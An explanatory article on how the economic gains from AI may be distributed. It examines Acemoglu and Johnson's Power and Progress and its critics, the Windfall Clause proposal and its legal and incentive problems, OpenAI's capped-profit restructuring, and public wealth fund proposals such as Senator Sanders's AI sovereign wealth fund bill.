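# Who captures AI's gains: Power and Progress, the Windfall Clause and proposals to share the wealth

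## Power and Progress: why new technology can enrich a few and leave workers behind

The economics of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns both how much wealth the technology will create and who will receive it. When a machine takes over people's work, the income from that work can go to the remaining workers, to customers through lower prices, or to the machine's owners. If most of it goes to owners, a country can grow much richer while most of its people do not. Proposals for preventing this include binding AI firms to give away extreme profits, giving the public a stake in those firms, and taxing AI to pay everyone a basic income. An older idea is to influence what firms build, so that less wealth needs redistributing afterwards.

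The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners of firms, buildings, machines and land. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, put the US labour share at 58% in 1981 and 52% in 2016. In American manufacturing it fell from 74% to 46%. Economic rent is income beyond what was needed to get someone to work or invest. If only one firm can make a chip that everyone wants, it can charge more than it would need to keep making the chip, and the extra income is rent. Rent is therefore the part of income that people can fight over without reducing output.

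### The productivity bandwagon

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Their book *Power and Progress* (2023) attacks the belief that higher productivity raises wages by itself, which they call the productivity bandwagon. On this view, a firm that becomes more productive wants to expand, so it hires, and when many firms do this at once, they bid up wages.

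Both steps can fail. The first depends on marginal productivity, the output one more worker would add, which can fall even as output per worker rises. Acemoglu and Johnson illustrate this with an old joke about a factory that employs one man and one dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the equipment. Output per worker is enormous, but a second man would add nothing, so the factory has no reason to hire one.

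A less extreme case, with invented numbers, shows the mechanism. Twenty people pack 1,000 boxes a day by hand. Each box is worth $5 after materials, and each packer earns $180 a day. The owner can buy either robots or a design tool that lets the packers make fitted boxes, worth $8 each, for fragile goods.

| Per day | Hand packing | Robots | Fitted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 20 | 5 | 20 |
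| Boxes | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Value of output | $5,000 | $7,500 | $8,000 |
| Output per worker | $250 | $1,500 | $400 |
| Value one more worker would add | $200 | $50 | $320 |
| Wages at $180 each | $3,600 | $900 | $3,600 |
| Labour share | 72% | 12% | 45% |
| Cost of new equipment | – | $2,000 | $500 |
| Left for the owner | $1,400 | $4,600 | $3,900 |

With robots, output per worker rises sixfold, but a sixth worker would add only $50 and cost $180, so the owner stops hiring. With fitted boxes, an extra worker adds $320, so the owner wants to hire more.

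The second step depends on power. At an unchanged wage, the owner keeps the whole gain from the fitted boxes too, and the labour share falls to 45%. If rival firms bid the wage up to $300, the labour share rises to 75%. Bargaining also matters in the robot factory. If the owner needs a normal return of $1,400 to stay in business, the other $3,200 is rent. If the five remaining workers won half of that rent, each would take home another $320 a day. The fifteen who left would get nothing, which limits what a union inside one firm can do.

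Acemoglu and Johnson give three reasons why workers may not share in the gains from new technology. Employers may coerce them, as slaveholders did when the cotton gin made plantations more profitable. Employers may face no competition for labour. And where a firm earns profits above the competitive level, pay depends on negotiation. American baseball players, for example, earned little in the 1950s and 1960s even as television brought in large sums, and earned much more once they had found ways to bargain.

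Automation need not hurt workers overall. Cheaper production can increase sales enough to create jobs elsewhere, and new technology can create new tasks. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite. The worst case is what *Power and Progress* calls "so-so automation", such as supermarket self-checkout, which replaces cashiers by shifting their work to customers and saves too little to create jobs elsewhere.

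### The historical record

In medieval Europe, windmills, better crop rotation and wider use of horses raised farm output. Peasants, who were close to 90% of the population, received almost none of the increase. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's own research centre, the nobility took the surplus and used it to build cathedrals while peasants stayed on the edge of starvation. The case is good evidence for the second condition, because the law tied many peasants to the land and rival lords could not bid for them. It is much weaker evidence about automation in a country where workers can quit.

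Britain's Industrial Revolution is a closer parallel. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. Cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, so the first wave of machines created well-paid work at the handloom. After the power loom arrived, a handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory wages stayed near 120. Average pay across the cotton industry, one of the most innovative sectors in the world, dropped from 200 pence to 108.

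Handloom weavers were certainly ruined, but the cause was less simple than *Power and Progress* suggests. By one estimate, weavers earned 40 shillings (480 pence) a week at their peak before 1800, so their pay had already halved by 1806, when almost all weaving was still done by hand. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. This influx probably explains a good part of the fall in pay, though power looms completed the weavers' ruin.

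Historians disagree more sharply about everyone else's wages, and their estimates depend on which wage series and price index they use. For 1770 to 1833, Acemoglu and Johnson list estimates of real wage growth from 8% to 40%, and even the highest is only about half a percent a year. They prefer the economic historian Robert Allen's price index, on which wages hardly moved until the late 1820s, to Gregory Clark's, on which the rise begins in the 1810s. They also accept that wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. That fits badly with the statement in *Power and Progress* that textile factories did not raise worker incomes "for almost a hundred years", though pay in the cotton factories themselves barely rose until about 1850.

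The economics writer Noah Smith raises a deeper objection in Noahpinion's *Book review*, using figures from the historian Nicholas Crafts. Between 1770 and 1820, real wages rose about 12% and output per worker about 16%. If so, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Profits climbed from 17% of national output in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords, and the labour share barely changed. The best reply is the cotton industry, where productivity soared while average pay halved. The British record therefore shows that productivity gains can bypass workers in the industry that drives them, for longer than many of those workers lived. It is weaker evidence that capital gained at labour's expense across the whole economy.

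*Power and Progress* takes its example of technology that helped workers from the twentieth century. American car makers employed a few thousand workers in 1899 and more than 400,000 in the 1920s. They automated heavily, but mass production also needed designers, machine operators, repairers and clerks. From 1945 to the mid-1970s, the wages of Americans with only a high school education grew about as fast as those of college graduates. After 1980 the two groups' wages diverged, and real earnings of people without a college education fell on average. The share of men aged 25 to 54 outside the labour market rose from about 6% in the 1960s to about 12%.

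Smith disputes this reading too. He notes that average real hourly compensation, including benefits, has kept rising since 1973, and he attributes the modest fall in the labour share mostly to land values. These claims weaken the case that automation has held back pay as a whole, but they are about averages and don't change the fact that the gap between workers has widened.

### Winning the argument

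Business owners in a democracy need other people's consent, whereas landlords could rely on force. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that owners get this consent through persuasion, by presenting the technology they prefer and stand to gain from as the common good. Their main example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat behind the Suez Canal, who persuaded investors to fund a canal across Panama. The project failed, and a great many people died. Acemoglu and Johnson see the same kind of persuasion in today's AI industry. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a research community whose highest goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, and they think this ideology draws effort away from tools that help workers.

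Smith finds the idea close to circular because the book defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, so anyone who gets their way had power by definition. He also objects to grouping a successful argument in an open society with slavery as forms of power. Both objections seem right, but they leave standing the narrower claim that founders and investors have far more say over what engineers build than the people whose jobs will change. That claim can be checked without a theory of power.

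### What the authors would do

The programme in *Power and Progress* begins with the public story about technology and with organisations strong enough to contest that story, above all trade unions. Policies come next, and Global Policy's *Book Review* lists the main ones, including breaking up large technology firms, reforming taxes, and taxing digital advertising so that platforms depend less on capturing attention. Acemoglu still supported much of this in a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He asks for equal tax rates on labour and capital, a digital advertising tax to reduce the power of dominant firms, subsidies for demonstration projects, and markets in which experts can sell high-quality data.

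An invented example shows how taxes can favour machines over workers. A worker earns $180 a day, and payroll taxes raise the cost to the firm to $225. A machine that does the same job for $200 costs more than the worker does before tax, but the firm buys it because it saves $25 a day. Taxing labour and machines equally would remove that incentive. *Power and Progress* does not propose a tax on automation itself, which it calls "currently not practical" because officials cannot reliably tell automation from other uses of software. It suggests instead subsidising technologies that raise the labour share.

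Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, should be the main answer. In the book's closing chapter, they treat it as an admission of defeat. They object that it sends money to people who do not need it and accepts a society in which a small talented class produces the wealth and everyone else lives on transfers. They already fear a "two-tiered society" and would rather spend the effort on creating good jobs. The strength of this argument depends on whether good jobs can be created, which is the point their critics challenge most strongly.

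### Can anyone steer innovation?

Smith mainly objects that the book never shows that firms have a "menu" of technologies to choose from. He could not find one example of a government or union pushing a company onto a different technical path for the sake of workers. He also argues that no one can forecast which inventions will raise the labour share. Experts expected AI to replace radiologists, for example, but demand for radiologists boomed. And he points out that wages rose fast for Chinese and Bangladeshi garment workers who used descendants of the same British machines.

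Acemoglu and Johnson reply, in effect, that invention follows incentives. Skilled labour was scarce in nineteenth-century America, so manufacturers standardised parts, which made unskilled workers more productive. This is a good example of prices steering technology without any official planning it. Their model for deliberate steering is the environmental movement, though they concede that the effects of software on wages are much harder to measure than effects on the climate. The garment workers are a difficult case for their argument. Their theory allows automation to raise wages when sales expand enough, as exports from Asia did, but then the design of the machine did not decide the outcome.

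The packing factory's owner buys the robots because they bring a profit of $4,600 a day, compared with $3,900 for the fitted boxes. But after equipment costs, daily output is worth $5,500 with the robots and $7,500 with the boxes. So the country gains from the robots only if the fifteen displaced packers can each produce more than about $133 a day somewhere else. If new jobs are plentiful, Smith is right and nobody should interfere, but otherwise the owner's choice makes the country poorer.

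Evidence on robots is mixed. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo found in 2020 that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the United States. Smith cites six other studies, from Canada, Spain, Japan and elsewhere, in which adopting robots or other advanced technology was mostly associated with more jobs. Several of those studies compare firms. A firm that automates may grow by taking business from rivals that then shrink, so these comparisons cannot show what happens across the whole economy. At least one of the six, though, looked at local labour markets and still found gains.

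The two sides differ less on policy than they seem to. Smith prefers stronger bargaining institutions and wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income. These policies require no forecasts, and they reward any firm that finds a use for more labour. Taxing labour and capital equally works the same way. His objection defeats only the proposal to subsidise technologies that officials expect to raise the labour share.

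*Economists Being Economists*, by the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, calls the book's stress on choice a truism, because the fact that history could have gone differently does not mean anyone could have picked the alternative. Sarewitz argues that firms adopt worker-friendly technology when tight labour markets and organised workers leave them no option. He adds that breaking up companies and training workers have little to do with choosing technologies, and that the real problem is the power of the large corporation. Acemoglu and Johnson could answer that they agree about power, since they write that a more inclusive vision can emerge "only if the basis of social power changes". But that would concede that workers can steer technology only after they have gained power, and the book offers little on how they could gain it. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests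 Is Heresy* (2026) makes a similar complaint from the left, defending Acemoglu against an attack in *The Economist* but finding his proposals too vague.

### AI in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 the two economists were still arguing that careful policy could let AI restore decent middle-class jobs, according to The Wire's *What happens to the weavers*. They tried to be more specific in a February 2026 paper with David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, which sorts technologies into five kinds. The first two make the worker or the tool faster, as a better cable stripper does for an electrician, and their effects on pay are uncertain. The third replaces the worker, as a cable-laying robot does. The fourth lets more people do specialised work. A pulse oximeter, for example, lets a medical technician do what once took a laboratory, which helps the technician and may hurt the people who ran the tests.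 The fifth creates new tasks, as computer networks did for electricians, and is the only kind the paper counts as unambiguously good for workers.

The economist Joshua Gans was unpersuaded and wrote in *wtf is pro worker ai* that he still did not know what the term meant. The examples in the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues lend his doubts some support. One is a Schneider Electric AI assistant that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faults and reportedly halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise demand for these workers, but they have no wage data, and a tool that halves the time a task takes could also let a company employ fewer people.

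A harder problem is how long new tasks will need people. Networks created work for electricians because no machine could install them. If an AI system can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, creating tasks no longer protects wages. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that a tool that let anyone do anything without expertise would remove labour's scarcity value. They expect AI to prove better at collaborating with people than at replacing them, because full automation requires near-flawless reliability. Much of the case for steering the technology rests on this judgement about what it will be able to do.

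Acemoglu bases his expectation of modest effects on his 2024 forecast for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the four numbers he multiplied: tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of the economy, 23% of those are profitable to automate, the average cost saving is 27%, and labour's share of the value is 53.5%. Their product is a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% into the same formula and got 6.8%, ten times as much. In 2026 Anton Korinek and colleagues used a similar method to produce scenarios ranging from 0.7% to 13.4% by 2030.

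The dispute is over inputs, which Acemoglu chose for the AI of 2024. Systems have since become far more capable, which should raise at least the share of tasks worth automating. Yet his forecast has barely changed. In June 2026 he expected a gain of about 0.55% over a decade, with roughly 5% of tasks profitably automated (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). He has also widened his argument from wages to democracy. In an exchange that Gans collected that October (Gans, 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*), Acemoglu argued that if AI matters half as much as its makers claim, democratic institutions should decide its direction. Gans worried that one of Acemoglu's proposals, confining AI to safe uses, would leave experimentation to a few.

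Official statistics do not yet show which forecast is right. US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That figure does not isolate AI's effect, and output per hour also rises when firms simply buy more equipment. Acemoglu's forecast amounts to 0.07 percentage points a year, far too small to see in such data. The most extreme of the Korinek scenarios averages 2.1 points a year, which would account for all the measured growth. Unless nothing else contributed, AI was not yet adding that much, though it could late in the decade. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that in the third quarter itself, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% while labour costs per unit of output fell 0.7%. These figures imply that hourly pay grew by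 about 2.9% before inflation, more slowly than output per hour. One quarter proves little, but if pay lagged productivity like this for years, it would suggest a weak bandwagon.

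## The Windfall Clause: a promise by AI firms to give away extreme profits

Acemoglu and Johnson want to change what firms build. Another approach is to ask firms to promise to share their profits if these become enormous. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI firm's shareholders could keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and the rest could go to humanity. He thought such a promise would cost a firm almost nothing, because hardly any firm would ever reach the ceiling.

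O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a proposed contract in *The Windfall Clause*. They worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and their funders included OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Firms would sign voluntarily, but the contract would then bind them to donate part of any windfall profits, meaning yearly pre-tax profits of about 1% or more of gross world product (GWP). GWP is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Firms would have to sign early, while nobody knows who will win and each firm is giving up only a small chance of a fortune. A firm that already expected to win would have much more to lose by signing.

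### How much a firm would owe

The report's illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit.

| Yearly profits as a share of GWP | Rate on profits within the bracket | The bracket in dollars, if GWP is $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
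| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

A firm with profits equal to 2% of gross world product (GWP) would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, and 20% on profits above 1% of GWP. In total, it would owe 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of its profits.

The chip designer Nvidia made roughly $140 billion before tax in the year to January 2026, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, made roughly $160 billion in 2025. With GWP at about $120 trillion, Nvidia would owe around $200 million and Alphabet around $400 million, less than 0.3% of profits in both cases. OpenAI loses money and would owe nothing. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one company, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, that earned enough to owe anything. Nvidia and Alphabet, both central to the AI boom, have since crossed the first threshold, but Alphabet's profits would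 still have to grow more than sevenfold to count as a windfall.

It is less clear that the clause would raise enough if a windfall did come. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP might be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe about $488 billion that year, or $49 for each of ten billion people. A firm that earned a tenth of GWP would owe about $485 per person. Such payments would matter a great deal to the world's poorest people, but they would not replace a wage in a rich country, so the clause's rates would be far too low if AI removed most jobs.

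### Why directors could sign

Company directors must act in the company's interest, so shareholders might well object to a promise to give away billions. Many large American corporations are incorporated in Delaware, where the law allows reasonable charitable gifts. Delaware courts take guidance from the federal tax code, which lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of taxable income. A firm with profits of 2% of GWP would already owe slightly more than 10% under the clause.

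O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as they do with stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, when one valuation put the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been an absurd salary for the head of such a small company, but the options were probably reasonable pay in 2005 because nobody could know what they would be worth.

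The report assumes that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year forever, starting in 2060. It reduces each payment by 10% for every year until it is due, which makes the whole stream worth about $65 billion in 2019. The expected cost of the clause is 1% of that, or $649 million. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives an expected cost of about $1.1 billion. The drug maker Gilead, the biggest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $447 million that year, so the promise would be expensive but not outlandish.

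The result depends heavily on the inputs. The report's formula gives about $170 billion if the windfall is ten years away instead of 41 and the chance is 10%, and no board could present that sum as ordinary corporate giving. The legal argument is therefore strongest for firms that will probably never pay. A signed commitment becomes more secure over time, however, because shareholders have about three years from the signing to challenge it, according to O'Keefe and colleagues' reading of Delaware law.

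### Who would spend the money

The report leaves open who would receive the money, but sketches three possible recipients: a fund whose experts would pay for whatever most improves human welfare, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a fund for AI projects that serve the United Nations' development goals. O'Keefe and colleagues would not spend everything on a universal basic income, because some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, seem to do more good per dollar than cash does. All three recipients could work worldwide, which is one of the main advantages the report claims over taxation, since a national tax on AI profits would mostly benefit citizens of the winning firm's country. Governments could still tax the windfall, and O'Keefe and colleagues think a well-designed global tax should replace the clause.

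A clause that doesn't specify who receives the money could do harm. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, the pseudonymous commentator Larks (2023) expects that the chief executive would direct it. Without the clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of a firm can spend 10% of its profits on anything. If the clause takes half of the profits, the executive's personal share falls to 5%, but the executive also directs the 50% that goes to good causes, possibly including political ones. This makes winning the race more attractive and losing to a rival with opposite politics worse.

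Larks suggests naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every firm. A clause that paid into an independent trust, like the report's second sketch, would answer the objection. But O'Keefe and colleagues also consider giving firms some influence over the spending to win their support, which would bring the problem back.

### Would firms sign, and could anyone hold them to it?

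O'Keefe and colleagues think signing the clause could be in a firm's own interest. It might please customers, attract researchers who care about the public good, and make governments less inclined to seize or heavily tax the firm later. The firm would get these benefits at once and would pay only much later, if ever.

If two firms have equal prospects and only one has promised away part of its profits, the other is the better investment, so the clause could help the less public-spirited firm win. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the firm could pay in shares instead of cash, and could give new investors a prior claim on windfall profits. But handing over $100 billion of new shares leaves the other shareholders $100 billion poorer, just as a cash payment would. Exempting new investors does protect them, but it also lets the firm reduce the fraction of its profits it gives away. Suppose the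 clause takes half the profits belonging to a firm's original 100 shares. After the firm issues 900 exempt shares, the clause takes only 5% of total profits. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if perverse incentives prove unavoidable.

*The Windfall Clause* has better answers to the simplest forms of evasion. The contract can count the profits of subsidiaries. A company cannot lawfully pay dividends with money it needs to meet its debts under the clause. If a company sells its AI to a firm that has not signed, the sale price counts as profit, so it gains nothing by selling at a fair price.

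A firm with extreme profits could afford to look for clever ways around the clause. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a critique from 2020, the AI safety researcher imagines a firm with yearly profits of $11 trillion. He reckons that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for a single year. If the drafters had a generous budget of $10 million, the firm could outspend them a million to one. Leike doubts that the ratio in any court case has been far above a thousand to one. He puts it below that even in the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two campaigners who had almost no money.

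Leike's figure is too high. Under the report's brackets, the firm would owe roughly $2 trillion at today's GWP, which still leaves a ratio of 200,000 to one. Extra spending on lawyers surely brings diminishing returns, since a judge can hear only so many arguments, but the firm needs to find only one loophole.

Even without a loophole, a firm might find it cheaper to break the contract than to keep it. John Bridge, then a law student, reached this conclusion about English law in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. English courts usually award damages for a broken contract, and they value an uncertain loss by how likely it was at the time of the breach. Suppose a firm privately estimates a 50% chance of owing $200 billion, an expected cost of $100 billion. If it breaks the contract now and a sceptical judge puts the chance at 2%, it pays $4 billion. If the judge thinks a windfall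 is pure speculation, the firm pays nothing. A firm could also sell its technology to a good-faith buyer before anyone could prove what it was worth, and the court would not undo the sale.

Bridge proposes that a panel of experts set the damages, or that the firm promise a special class of shares, because English courts are more willing to enforce a promise to deliver something unique than a promise to pay money. He considers neither option foolproof.

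In a companion piece, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge says that if firms loudly publicise their pledges and urge rivals to join, a British regulator could treat the pledges as an arrangement to restrict competition, which would make them void. He considers this unlikely but advises firms to keep fairly quiet. That advice fits badly with O'Keefe and colleagues' case for signing, which relies on public goodwill.

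All these arguments assume that courts still have power over the firm. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the recipients' legal costs, and giving the recipients a stake in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in court. An early stake looks the most useful, because the recipients would own something before the firm became so powerful. But it would also make signing more expensive, and the clause's main attraction was that signing cost little.

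### A model of the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, suggest another reason for firms to sign, which is that the clause could protect them from disaster. They adapt an earlier mathematical model of a race to build transformative AI. Each firm chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. More capable firms move faster, and higher safety levels slow them down. The fastest firm wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

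The winner chooses a level of safety that depends on its lead in capability and on "enmity", a measure of how much firms dislike losing. At an enmity of 0, a firm values a rival's victory as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

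A Windfall Clause makes losing less painful, because part of the prize goes to causes that the losers also value. Let τ be the share of the prize that firms pledge, and let *d* be the fraction by which they value a donated dollar less than one they keep. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*). The table applies this formula to the example above, assuming firms value a donated dollar at 70 cents (*d* = 0.3).

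| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Expected value to the winner (whole prize = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 68% | 0.58 |
| 68% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.70 |

The winner does best by pledging about two thirds of the prize, because it no longer faces a 60% chance of ending up with nothing.

In the main case that Bova and colleagues examine, two firms choose a clause before either knows who is ahead. Both gain from pledging the entire prize if they value a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, for example because more firms have joined. Once firms learn their positions, they usually still prefer the clause to having none. But a leader far enough ahead to choose full safety without the clause only loses by paying, so it would want to leave.

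These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one winner, that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. They also assume that firms keep their word, which Leike and Bridge doubt, and that firms value the donations equally whoever wins, which would be false if, as Larks fears, each chief executive chose the causes. The size of the pledge matters too. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets, a firm with profits of 2% of GWP gives away about a tenth of them. In the example, a pledge of that size raises the chance of avoiding disaster only from 40% to 43%, so a clause mild enough for firms to accept might do little for safety.

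### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it moved its work from a nonprofit into a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company.

OpenAI removed the cap before any investor came close to reaching it. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the structure had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not with many strong competitors. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had made part of its funding conditional on a restructuring, which supports the objection that investors prefer firms without such promises. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and it now has ordinary, uncapped shares. The nonprofit, renamed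 the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to AI Coachella Valley's *OpenAI Foundation Commits $250M to AI Economic Transition Work* (2026). It also received a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

As a simplified example of such an exchange, suppose investors put $10 billion into a company and can each earn up to 100 times their money, or $1 trillion in total. A nonprofit receives either everything above that cap or 26% of all returns.

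| Total returns to owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

The stake is worth more if the company does very well, but much less in the extreme case the cap was meant for. The warrant would narrow that gap, though how much depends on its terms. In return, the foundation has wealth it can use now. It has committed $25 billion in total, and in May 2026 it announced a first $250 million to help people through the economic changes AI brings.

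The stake also compares well with the Windfall Clause. Ignoring tax, 26% of a firm's profits is more than O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets would take until the firm earned about 13% of gross world product. Shares have weaknesses too, since a company need not pay dividends and can shrink an owner's percentage by issuing more shares. But they don't depend on a firm keeping a promise decades later, when it has become very expensive. OpenAI has also reportedly offered the US government a 5% stake.

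### From a contract to policy advice

No leading AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause. In 2023 Larks knew of no firm that had backed a similar promise with a legally binding trust. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, still called the clause a proposal in late 2024.

By then, the Future of Life Institute had been designing a body to receive the money for some time. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund in which everyone on earth would hold a share. The fund would provide an income floor, starting with the poorest. The institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit, also called the Windfall Trust.

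The Windfall Trust now mainly advises on policy. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments for AI's economic effects. The trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents its collection of proposals for responding to job losses and concentrated wealth. In July 2026 the trust brought 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington to plan for two different economic futures, as Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports.

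OpenAI helped pay for the original report and now supports this work too. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces a grant for the trust to expand its working groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and to start an international one. The trust and 13 other projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models.

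## Public wealth funds: giving citizens a stake in AI companies

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its nonprofit exchanged a claim on distant profits for immediate ownership of shares. Several American politicians and AI companies now propose giving the public a similar stake. A sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) would hold shares in AI companies and use the income for citizens.

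### How Alaska and Norway share oil wealth

Alaska's voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976, shortly before oil began to flow from the state's Arctic coast. The fund receives at least a quarter of the royalties companies pay to extract the state's oil and minerals. A state corporation invests the money in shares, bonds and property around the world. Politicians cannot spend the original deposits without changing the state constitution, but each year they can withdraw up to 5% of the fund's average value over recent years. The legislature divides this sum between public services and an equal payment to each resident.

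Alaska's fund holds over $89 billion and paid residents $1,000 each in 2025, according to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that cites Alaska as a model. Alaska has about 740,000 residents, so the fund holds roughly $120,000 per person. The state withdraws more than $5,000 per person each year, so most of that money goes to its budget rather than to residents.

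Norway puts all of the state's net income from oil and gas into its fund, which is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. The income comes from a 78% tax on oil profits, the state's stakes in oil fields and its shares in the oil company Equinor. The central bank manages the fund under the finance ministry's rules. Governments aim to spend about 3% of the fund a year through the ordinary budget, rather than paying citizens directly. The fund invests only outside Norway and may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any company.

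### How AI shares differ from oil

Alaska and Norway already controlled their oil, whereas AI companies belong to founders, employees and investors. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, emphasizes this difference, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Senator Bernie Sanders, the bill's sponsor, replies that AI companies also exploit a public resource, because they trained their models on the writing, art and conversation of millions of people. That is a fair reason to deny the owners a right to everything, but it doesn't establish how large the public's share should be.

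Oil funds also reduce risk by turning income from one industry into shares in thousands of companies, whereas a fund that held only AI shares would concentrate risk. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026 at a price that valued it at $1.77 trillion. It was worth $2.1 trillion by the end of its first day of trading, and a sell-off in AI shares came later, according to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026).

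And owning a valuable company may not bring in any cash. Nvidia paid out only about $1 billion in dividends from its roughly $140 billion in yearly pre-tax profits. It spent some $40 billion buying back its own shares, but a fund that cannot sell its shares gets no cash from a buyback. The fund just ends up owning a slightly larger percentage of the company.

### Senator Sanders's bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced his bill on 18 June 2026. It covers companies with at least $200 million in yearly sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax of half its stock. A company with 100 shares could pay by issuing 100 new ones to the fund, which would reduce an investor's 10% stake to 5%. Companies that reach the threshold later would have 90 days to pay the tax.

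A company such as Alphabet, which sells both AI and advertising, would have 90 days to split the two businesses. According to Leddy, the AI business could not own, lend to or share directors with the rest. The split would confine the tax to AI but cut Google's AI researchers off from the advertising profits that help pay for their work.

A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate the members from a list that Congress supplies, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would include experts in AI safety and in managing large funds, and others to represent labour, privacy and public safety. The fund would spend 5% of its value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing.

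In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office promises everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since a 5% annual payout from $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people. But these payments would use the whole payout, leaving nothing for health care or housing.

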